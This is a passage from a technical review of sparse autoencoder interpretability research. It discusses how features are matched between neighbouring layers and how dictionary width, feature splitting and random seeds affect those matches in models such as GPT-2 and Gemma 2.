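A control can measure the chance rate directly. For each target, we would draw five random features from the same earlier dictionary, with about the same activation frequencies as the target's real candidates, and count how often at least one is active when the target is. Repeating this many times gives a chance rate $c$. Laptev and colleagues' random choice does not measure this rate, since it picks from the target's own top five candidates.

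A stricter control would give each target the five predecessors of another target whose candidates have similar frequencies. Each list would keep its internal structure, including families of features that are active together. Choosing the other target from features active in similar texts would also control for shared topics.

If $m$ is the share of cases with an active candidate, and chance matches are equally likely in all the remaining cases, the share $g$ with a match beyond chance follows from

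$$m=g+(1-g)\,c,\qquad g=\frac{m-c}{1-c}.$$

Suppose top-1 matching finds an active predecessor in 60% of cases with a chance rate of 2%, and top-5 matching does so in 80% with a chance rate of 10%. After correcting for chance, the shares are 59% and 78%, so most of the gain is real. But if the chance rate for top-5 were 50%, its corrected share would be 60%, and almost all of the gain would disappear. We can't tell from the existing results which case is closer to reality.

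### Carrying activations from layer 14 to layer 15

In another of Laptev and colleagues' experiments, additional matches made the result worse. They encoded the residual stream after layer 14 with its SAE, used a transition matrix to turn the feature activations $z^{(14)}$ into activations for layer 15's features, and decoded those with layer 15's SAE. Leaving out the scaling of activations,

$$\hat h^{(15)}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(15)}\,T\,z^{(14)}+b_{\mathrm{dec}}^{(15)}.$$

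They then measured how much of the variance $\hat h^{(15)}$ explained in layer 15's real vectors. The simplest matrix, top-1 with ones and zeros, explained the most. They also tried matrices with several values of $k$ that kept the products of the weights instead of replacing them with ones. A top-2 matrix with folded weights explained more than the one-to-one permutation that Balagansky and colleagues introduced, but less than the top-1 matrix.

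The permutation is at a disadvantage because it can use each earlier feature only once, even if that feature is a good match for several targets. Larger $k$ gives poor results for a different reason. If the two dictionaries are the same size and each target has $k$ links, the matrix passes each earlier activation to $k$ targets on average, and the decoder adds all of them. Suppose that two neighbouring layers have the same two features, with a cosine of 0.6 between them, and that only the first is active, with strength 2. Top-1 matching reproduces the vector exactly. Top-2 with cosine weights also activates the second feature at 1.2, which adds a squared error of 1.44, or 36% of the vector's squared length. With weights of 1, the second feature would have a strength of 2 and the error would be 100%, no better than predicting zero.

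Top-5 matching can find more active predecessors and still be a poor way to carry activations forward, because one active candidate is enough for the count, while the reconstruction adds all the candidates together. A second candidate may help on tokens where the first is inactive but create an error wherever both links carry the same information.

The test covers only one pair of layers, in the part of Gemma 2 2B where features already match well. Explained variance also depends mainly on strong and frequent features, so a better match for a rare feature would hardly affect it. The result is a good reason not to use several fixed links for reconstruction, but it is weak evidence about whether the unmatched features have several parents. Testing that requires fitting the weights, so that each link can contribute part of the feature.

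### Learning the map between dictionaries

#### Predicting what the later SAE misses

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) used regression to test whether earlier SAEs contain information that a later one misses. They studied the reconstruction error $x-\hat x$ of an SAE with 16,384 features, about 60 of them active per token, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They predicted this error from the reconstructions of SAEs for the previous residual stream, the MLP output and the attention output, one at a time. They fitted the regressions on about 150,000 tokens and tested them on about 97,000.

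These reconstructions explained 6% to 10% of the error, depending on the source. They explained 4% to 14% of what Engels and colleagues call nonlinear error, the part that no linear function of $x$ predicts. The layer 20 SAE's own output explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but the researchers warn that this figure may be misleading because the nonlinear error is partly a function of that output.

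By comparison, a linear map from $x$ predicted about half of the total error. Apart from a normalisation step, $x$ is the sum of the three sources, so complete reconstructions of all three would together contain nearly the same information as $x$. The low figures for the separate sources suggest that the earlier SAEs miss much of what the later one misses, although the three combined might predict more of the error than each did alone.

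The experiment predicts errors, not feature activations, so it does not show how many unmatched features have a source in an earlier dictionary. A similar regression could show this by predicting each unmatched feature's pre-activation, first from the previous SAE's reconstruction and then from the full vector that the previous SAE encodes. If the full vector predicts the pre-activation well and the reconstruction does not, the previous SAE probably missed the information, and no value of $k$ would have found it.

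#### Transcoder weights

A transcoder has the same structure as an SAE but predicts a different vector from the one it reads. Usually, it reads the stream before an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features describe what the MLP does. Laptev and colleagues compare transition matrices with earlier work that used transcoder weights to trace the sources of a feature. If an earlier feature $k$ has activation $z_k$ and decoder direction $d_k$, and a later feature $i$ has encoder direction $e_i$, the contribution of $k$ to the input of $i$ is

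$$z_k\,(d_k\cdot e_i).$$

The second factor is the weight product introduced earlier. Only the first factor, the activation, depends on the text, so a feature with a weaker link in the weights can contribute more than one with a stronger link. For example, a feature with an activation of 0.5 and a weight of 0.9 contributes 0.45, while one with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4 contributes 1.2. Ranking features by contribution can therefore give different predecessors on different tokens, unlike a fixed top-k list.

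Transcoders could also find the parents of some conjunctions. In the earlier example, a neuron computes $\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1.5)$ and writes the result in a new direction $v$. A ReLU transcoder can represent this with one feature whose encoder detects both parents and whose decoder direction is $v$. Both parents then link strongly to the transcoder feature, which links strongly to the target, even though the target's direction is perpendicular to both parents. But the weights alone don't identify the conjunction, because the links would be the same with a bias of 0 instead of −1.5, and either parent alone would then activate the feature.

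#### Training features to predict the next layer

Kaneko and colleagues change the dictionaries themselves so that their features correspond better. In their method, sparse-to-sparse learning (S2S), each layer has an encoder that produces a sparse code and a decoder that predicts the next layer's vector. Training has two phases. In the first, the decoder learns to predict the next vector with 64 active features. In the second, training starts at the last layer and works backwards with 32 active features. Each layer's prediction passes through the next layer's encoder, which stays fixed, and training minimises

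$$\lVert \hat z^{(t+1)}-z^{(t+1)}\rVert_2^2,$$

where $z^{(t+1)}$ is the real sparse code of the next layer and $\hat z^{(t+1)}$ the predicted one.

S2S was tested on eight models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries 16 times as wide as the model's vectors. One measure, the Top-5 ratio, uses the weight products $e_i\cdot d_k$ between neighbouring layers. It is the share of an earlier feature's total absolute weight that goes to its five strongest targets. In GPT-2 Large, the ratio was 0.231 for ordinary SAEs and 0.545 for S2S.

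These ratios are surprisingly high, even for ordinary SAEs. In GPT-2 small, each dictionary has 12,288 features in 768 dimensions. If all encoder vectors had length 1 and all but five pointed in random directions, five perfect matches would make up only about 1.4% of the total, because thousands of tiny products add up. The ratio for ordinary SAEs was 0.206, or 20.6%. Either most products are much smaller than random directions would give, or some encoder vectors are much longer than others, which would raise the ratio without making any feature a better match.

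A second measure, $R^2$, shows how well a linear regression predicts the next layer's encoder outputs, before the active features are chosen, from those of the current layer. Kaneko and colleagues compared S2S with two controls. The identity control uses the current vector unchanged as the prediction for the next layer. The direct map learns a full matrix from one sparse code to the next, without going through the model's own vector space. The table gives averages over the eight models, and its last column shows how far the model's output distribution moves when the prediction replaces the real vector, so lower is better.

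| Method | Top-5 ratio | $R^2$ | Change in output (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | undefined | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| Direct map | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.185 |
| S2S | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.048 |

The direct map has the most concentrated links but predicts the next layer no better than the identity control. A learned map can therefore appear to match features cleanly even when the matches aren't useful. Ordinary SAEs had an average $R^2$ of 0.31, which is also close to that of the identity control.

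The gain from S2S does not come from the additional training. In GPT-2 Large, a control with the same training schedule, but with the next layer's full vector as its target, reached an $R^2$ of 0.374, compared with 0.600 for S2S. Forcing all layers to share one encoder gave worse results than ordinary SAEs.

However, $R^2$ may depend more on the later dictionary than on the earlier one. The current layer's dictionary has 16 times as many features as the layer has dimensions, so its encoder outputs almost certainly determine the layer's whole vector, whichever features it has learned. A higher $R^2$ then means that the next layer's features detect information that is easier to predict from that vector. S2S favours features that are useful for later layers, and Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge that it may suppress others. S2S could therefore reduce the number of unmatched features partly by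 leaving them out of the dictionary.

They also caution that their measures of correspondence overlap with the training objective, and they rely more on experiments that change or remove features. In GPT-2 Large, they followed individual features over several layers. A feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" had a strong successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17, with 27% to 31% of its weight going to the strongest target. Other features had no single counterpart, even though the training was designed to link the layers. A feature for speech, for example, split into one for content and one for attribution, with 22% and 18% of the weight.

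A small test of whether paired features have the same meaning gave similar results. The researchers sampled 50 features from layer 17 and paired each with its strongest target in the next layer. One language model described the features, and another judged whether the two descriptions in each pair referred to the same concept. It judged that they did in 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of pairs from e2e-SAE (a method that trains SAEs to preserve the model's output), and 2% of random pairs. All of these comparisons start from an earlier feature and look for its successor. To count features with no predecessor, the researchers would have to start from each feature in the later layer and look for the earlier feature most strongly linked to it.

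## What is gained by wider dictionaries

A wider dictionary might contain a predecessor that the earlier SAE never learned, which a longer list of candidates can't recover. However, widening a dictionary also splits features. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites an example in which a narrow SAE had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and a wider SAE had separate features for its digits, its letters and the ASCII characters it encodes. If a later layer has a general base64 feature, widening the earlier dictionary replaces one good predecessor with three weaker ones.

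### Widening one layer or both

Suppose an earlier layer's narrow dictionary has perpendicular features for days of the week ($w$) and meetings ($g$). A wider dictionary keeps $g$, adds a perpendicular feature $m$ for the phrase "make sure", and replaces $w$ with seven features, one for each day. The feature for day $i$ has the direction $0.6\,w+0.8\,u_i$, where $u_i$ is specific to that day and perpendicular to $w$, $g$ and $m$. The later layer's four-feature dictionary stays the same.

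| Later feature | Direction | Best cosine, narrow | Best cosine, wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| weekdays | $w$ | 1 | 0.6 |
| "make sure" | $m$ | 0 | 1 |
| Monday | $0.6\,w+0.8\,u_1$ | 0.6 | 1 |
| day of a meeting | $0.8\,w+0.6\,g$ | 0.8 | 0.6 |

With a cut-off of 0.7, two of the four features are unmatched whichever dictionary is used, but the wider dictionary changes which two. The features for "make sure" and Monday gain matches, while those for weekdays and the day of a meeting lose theirs. The day of a meeting is a combination feature that had matched only because one of its parents was so strong.

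The split harms matching by activity more. If the weekday feature is active equally often on all seven days, its top-1 predecessor is active on only a seventh of those tokens. Keeping seven candidates would solve this. Scores based on weights can fall too. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) shows that when two features share the role of one, each gets a scaled-down version of the single feature's attention score. Both scores can then fall below a cut-off that the single feature's score would have passed.

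Widening the later dictionary as well adds more features to match. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 later features are unmatched, and that doubling the earlier dictionary gives 100 of them a match but takes the match away from 40 features that had one, leaving 340 unmatched. If the later dictionary then doubles by keeping its original features and adding 1,000 new ones, 450 of which have no match, the number unmatched rises to 790. That is nearly double the original 400, although the unmatched share, 39.5%, is almost the same as at the start. But widening both dictionaries can also restore some matches lost to splitting, because seven later features for single days of the week can match seven earlier ones.

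### What a wider dictionary adds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs of different widths on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small and compared them to find out how much of a wider dictionary is new. The narrowest had 768 features and the widest 98,304, but the average number active per token stayed between 35 and 44.

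SAE stitching moves features from one SAE into another and measures the effect on the reconstruction. If feature $i$ of the larger SAE has activation $f_i(x)$ and decoder direction $d_i$, adding it to the smaller SAE changes the reconstruction from $\hat x$ to $\hat x+f_i(x)\,d_i$. If the error falls, the feature carries information that the smaller SAE missed. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the stitched SAE includes it twice.

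Testing every combination of features would take too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity to divide the larger SAE's features into two groups. They call a feature novel if its highest similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2), and a reconstruction feature if it is above. This is top-1 matching with a cut-off, applied to two dictionary widths instead of two layers.

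*Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier write-up by Bussmann and Leask, classifies about 35% of features in larger SAEs as novel and 65% as reconstruction features. It also reports the results of adding each feature of the 1,536-wide SAE to the 768-wide one.

| Type of feature | Error falls | Error rises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (best cosine up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |

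One novel feature in the larger SAE responds to "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, responds to words such as "suggest" and "report". On tokens where the "make sure" feature is active, the smaller SAE's squared error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 for the larger SAE. Adding all 657 novel features to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

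The threshold separates the two groups well but not perfectly. Almost all novel features lowered the error, but so did about a third of the reconstruction features. A feature can therefore have a match above 0.7 and still carry some information that the other dictionary lacks.

#### Why the threshold differs between models

A simple calculation gives nearly the same value as the 0.7 threshold, which Bussmann and Leask describe as somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length $a$, and the smaller SAE captures a share $R^2$ of its squared length, leaving a squared error of $a^2(1-R^2)$. Adding the feature at full strength supplies the missing part but duplicates the rest, so the squared error becomes $a^2R^2$, which is lower only if $R^2$ is below one half. If the smaller SAE captures the vector with a single feature, $R$ is the cosine between the two features, and the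 break-even point is $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71.

Leask and colleagues found a lower threshold in Gemma 2 2B, where they compared Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 features at layer 12. Features of the wider SAE tended to increase the error once their best cosine exceeded 0.4. A single feature with a cosine of 0.4 accounts for only 16% of the squared length, so if the calculation holds, several features of the narrower SAE must together have captured about half of it. A cut-off of 0.7 between layers of Gemma 2 2B would therefore count many features as unmatched even though combinations of features in the earlier dictionary represent much of their content.

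#### Different widths in neighbouring layers

The GPT-2 result also shows that features can lack a match because one layer's dictionary is wider than the other's. Of the 1,536 features in the wider dictionary, 657 (43%) had no match above 0.7 in the 768-wide dictionary, although both SAEs reconstruct the same vectors. If the narrower dictionary had belonged to one layer and the wider one to the next, 43% of the later features would have been unmatched even if the layer between them had left the vectors unchanged.

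Random variation between training runs probably explains little of this. Leask and colleagues also trained SAEs with 3,072 features from different seeds, and 94% of the features in one had a match above 0.7 in another. At these small widths, giving the earlier layer as many features as the later one could therefore remove most of the misses caused by too small a dictionary.

### Wide features as combinations

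Some reconstruction features in the larger SAEs were similar to several features of the smaller SAE, which suggested that they were combinations. To test this, Leask and colleagues trained meta-SAEs. A meta-SAE is trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a model's activations, and it rewrites each direction as a sum of a few simpler ones, called meta-features.

A meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-features decomposed the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide GPT-2 SAE. Each direction activated four meta-features on average. The Albert Einstein feature activated meta-features for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The feature for the Android operating system activated meta-features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

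The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. To test the descriptions, GPT-4o mini was given the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked to pick the feature's own description out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 sampled features, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong answers described random features, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough.

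The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-feature's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse. This is good evidence that many features of a wide dictionary are partly sums of features from a narrow one, although 45% of the variance remains unexplained.

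A typical wide feature would therefore match a narrow dictionary poorly. If four perpendicular meta-features each account for an equal part of the 55%, each has a cosine of about 0.37 with the wide feature, and their best linear combination has a cosine of 0.74 with it.

#### Absence and composition

Widening the earlier layer's dictionary can add a missing feature, but it does not turn a combination into a single feature of that layer. The wider dictionary may contain the same combination, such as its own Einstein feature, which would then match the later feature. But the two SAEs may combine the parts differently. If two features are each the sum of four perpendicular parts of equal length, and they share two of those parts, their cosine is only 0.5.

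Widening can even create combination features where the narrow dictionary had none. Leask and colleagues give an example similar to the earlier toy model, with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can represent them with six features, while a larger one can use nine, one for each combination. If the later layer has a feature for blue, it has an exact match in the small dictionary but only three partial matches in the larger one, each with a cosine of 0.71 and active on a third of the blue inputs. The best weighted sum of all nine features still has a cosine of only 0.91 with blue.

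### Whether split features return at larger widths

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that splitting is a temporary effect. In their theory, a model builds its vectors from a fixed set of elementary features, and wider SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common, as long as enough features can be active.

One example has a general feature for pets and specific features for dogs and cats. If the earlier layer's dictionary has room for only one feature, it learns something close to "pet". With room for two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", and no feature is active for all pets. With room for three, it can learn each one separately. A pet feature in the later layer would therefore have a counterpart when the earlier dictionary has room for one feature or three, but not when it has room for two.

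The researchers tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. Of the features in the 4,096-feature SAEs, 73% in one model and 69% in the other had a match of at least 0.7 in every wider SAE. When matches were measured by correlation of activations, the shares were 60% and 66%. Most of the narrow dictionary's features therefore remained in the wider ones, which suggests that most features in a later layer that have a match in a narrow dictionary would also have one in a wider dictionary.

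They also found features that split and returned. The table follows the feature that best detects words starting with "a" and shows what share of the words with each two-letter beginning it detects.

| Dictionary width | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the 2,048-wide dictionary, the feature has nearly the same direction as in the widest one, but separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" fire in its place on most of its words. Matching by direction would still find this predecessor, but matching by activity would miss it on most of those words.

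However, the wider SAEs in this experiment also had more active features per text, 128 at the largest widths and 32 at the smallest. When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 at every width, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mainly result from allowing too few active features. This could partly explain why their results differ from those of Leask and colleagues, who made their dictionaries 128 times as wide but kept the number of active features almost constant.

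Other evidence is less encouraging. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* argues on theoretical grounds that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting hierarchies. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) found that as transcoder dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the number of features used grew almost in proportion, which the paper attributes to splitting rather than to new features. Neither the transcoders nor the embedding models directly test residual stream SAEs. Peng and colleagues name such a test as a natural next step.

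Some results for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B suggest that wider dictionaries make matching by activity less reliable. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) examined how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to those that activate it. At layer 12, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. The decline remained after controlling for how often features were active. A predecessor from the widest dictionaries would therefore more often fail to activate on text where it should. Absorption, which is more common in wider SAEs, adds to the problem.

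### The limit set by random seeds

The overlap between two SAEs trained on the same layer from different seeds gives a rough ceiling for matching between layers. If this ceiling falls as dictionaries widen, using wider dictionaries at both layers will leave a larger share of features unmatched, even if the model passes everything from one layer to the next.

Peng and colleagues measured the overlap at three widths in one of their embedding models, counting one-to-one matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

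| Width | Matched in another seed | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (91.8%) | 42 |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 532 |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 14,912 |

The number of reproducible features keeps growing as the dictionary widens, but only about half of the features added between widths 4,096 and 32,768 have a match in the other seed. With independent seeds, the lowest unmatched share we could expect would rise from 13% to about 46% if both layers' dictionaries were widened over this range. Paulo and Belrose also found that overlap between seeds fell as width increased in Pythia 160M.

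The trend does not always hold. Gerasimov and colleagues measured the share of stable features, those that reappear in at least 95% of other runs, for several layers of three models.

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65% | 65% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56% | 55% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68% | 63% | 51% |
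| GPT-2, layer 4 | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 42% | 56% | 63% |

As dictionaries widened in Gemma 2 2B, the stable share fell at all three layers, but features that almost never reappear stayed below 5% at every width, so the decline comes from features that reappear in only some runs. In the early layers of GPT-2 and Pythia, wider dictionaries were more reproducible. The stable share suggests which way the ceiling moves, but the two aren't equal, because features that reappear in half of the runs also provide some matches.

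The ceiling is different if only the earlier dictionary widens. The target features stay the same, so the relevant comparison is between a narrow dictionary and a wider one on the same layer. In the embedding models, about 70% of the features in the 4,096-wide dictionary had a match in every wider dictionary, so at least that share had a match in any one of them. Widening only the earlier dictionary therefore avoids much of the fall in overlap that comes with widening both.

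### Measuring the effect between layers

No one appears to have published a measurement of how the share of features without a match in a neighbouring layer changes with dictionary width. The closest result is from Gerasimov and colleagues, who counted the GPT-2 features that have a match in the next layer, but they used only one width, 16,384, and did not look for matches in the previous layer.

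Existing SAEs would allow a first test. Gemma Scope covers every layer of Gemma 2 2B at widths of 16,384 and about 65,000, and *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, lists dictionaries of up to about a million features for layers 5, 12 and 19. Researchers could keep layer 13's 16,384-feature dictionary fixed and match it to progressively wider dictionaries from layer 12. The wider dictionaries for layers 5 and 19 would allow the same test earlier and later in the model. Gemma Scope 2 also offers more than one width, and *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used its Gemma-3-27B SAEs with about 16,000 and 262,000 features.

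The procedure would be as follows:

1. For each width, choose the layer 12 SAE whose average number of active features is closest to a fixed value, such as 70.
2. For each target feature, record the best cosine, whether it passes 0.7, and how often the top-1 predecessor is active when the target is.
3. Repeat the search with the narrow and wide layer 12 dictionaries pooled into one list.
4. Replace each earlier dictionary with the same number of random directions and record the best cosine again.

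The pooled list separates the two effects of widening because it contains both the new features and the old ones. Let $U_N$, $U_W$ and $U_P$ be the shares of targets with no match by direction in the narrow dictionary, the wide dictionary and the pooled list. Then $U_N-U_P$ is the share of targets that gain a match from the wider dictionary, and $U_W-U_P$ is the share that lose one. If the three shares were 40%, 36% and 30%, the net improvement of 4 percentage points would combine a gain of 10 and a loss of 6. The pooled list would also be a better source of predecessors than either dictionary alone.

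Chance matches by direction should have little effect on the result, because the best cosine expected by chance rises only slightly with width. Even if the dictionaries effectively filled only 256 dimensions, it would rise from about 0.25 at 16,384 features to about 0.30 at a million, still far below 0.7. The random directions used to estimate it should have the same covariance as the real decoder directions, so that they are concentrated in the same dimensions. Chance matches by activity would become rarer with width, because each feature would be active less often. With 75 features active per token, the average feature is active on 0.46% of tokens at the smallest width and on 0.007% at the largest.

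Because Gemma Scope's dictionaries share a seed, the first step of this comparison probably understates how much widening helps. The 16,384-wide dictionaries of layers 12 and 13 probably started from the same directions, which would make them match unusually well. A wider dictionary has a different shape, so it probably lacks this advantage. Starting the comparison at a width of about 65,000 would avoid the problem, as would training a new target dictionary from another seed.

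If Peng and colleagues are right, keeping the number of active features fixed causes some of the splitting that the experiment is meant to measure. A second series, in which the number of active features grows with width, would show whether lost matches return. Researchers could test the effect of widening both layers by using existing SAEs to compare neighbouring layers at 16,384 and at about 65,000 features, although the shared seed would probably raise the number of matches at both widths. Testing wider dictionaries than these would require new SAEs, because the layers of Gemma 2 2B that have them are not next to each other.
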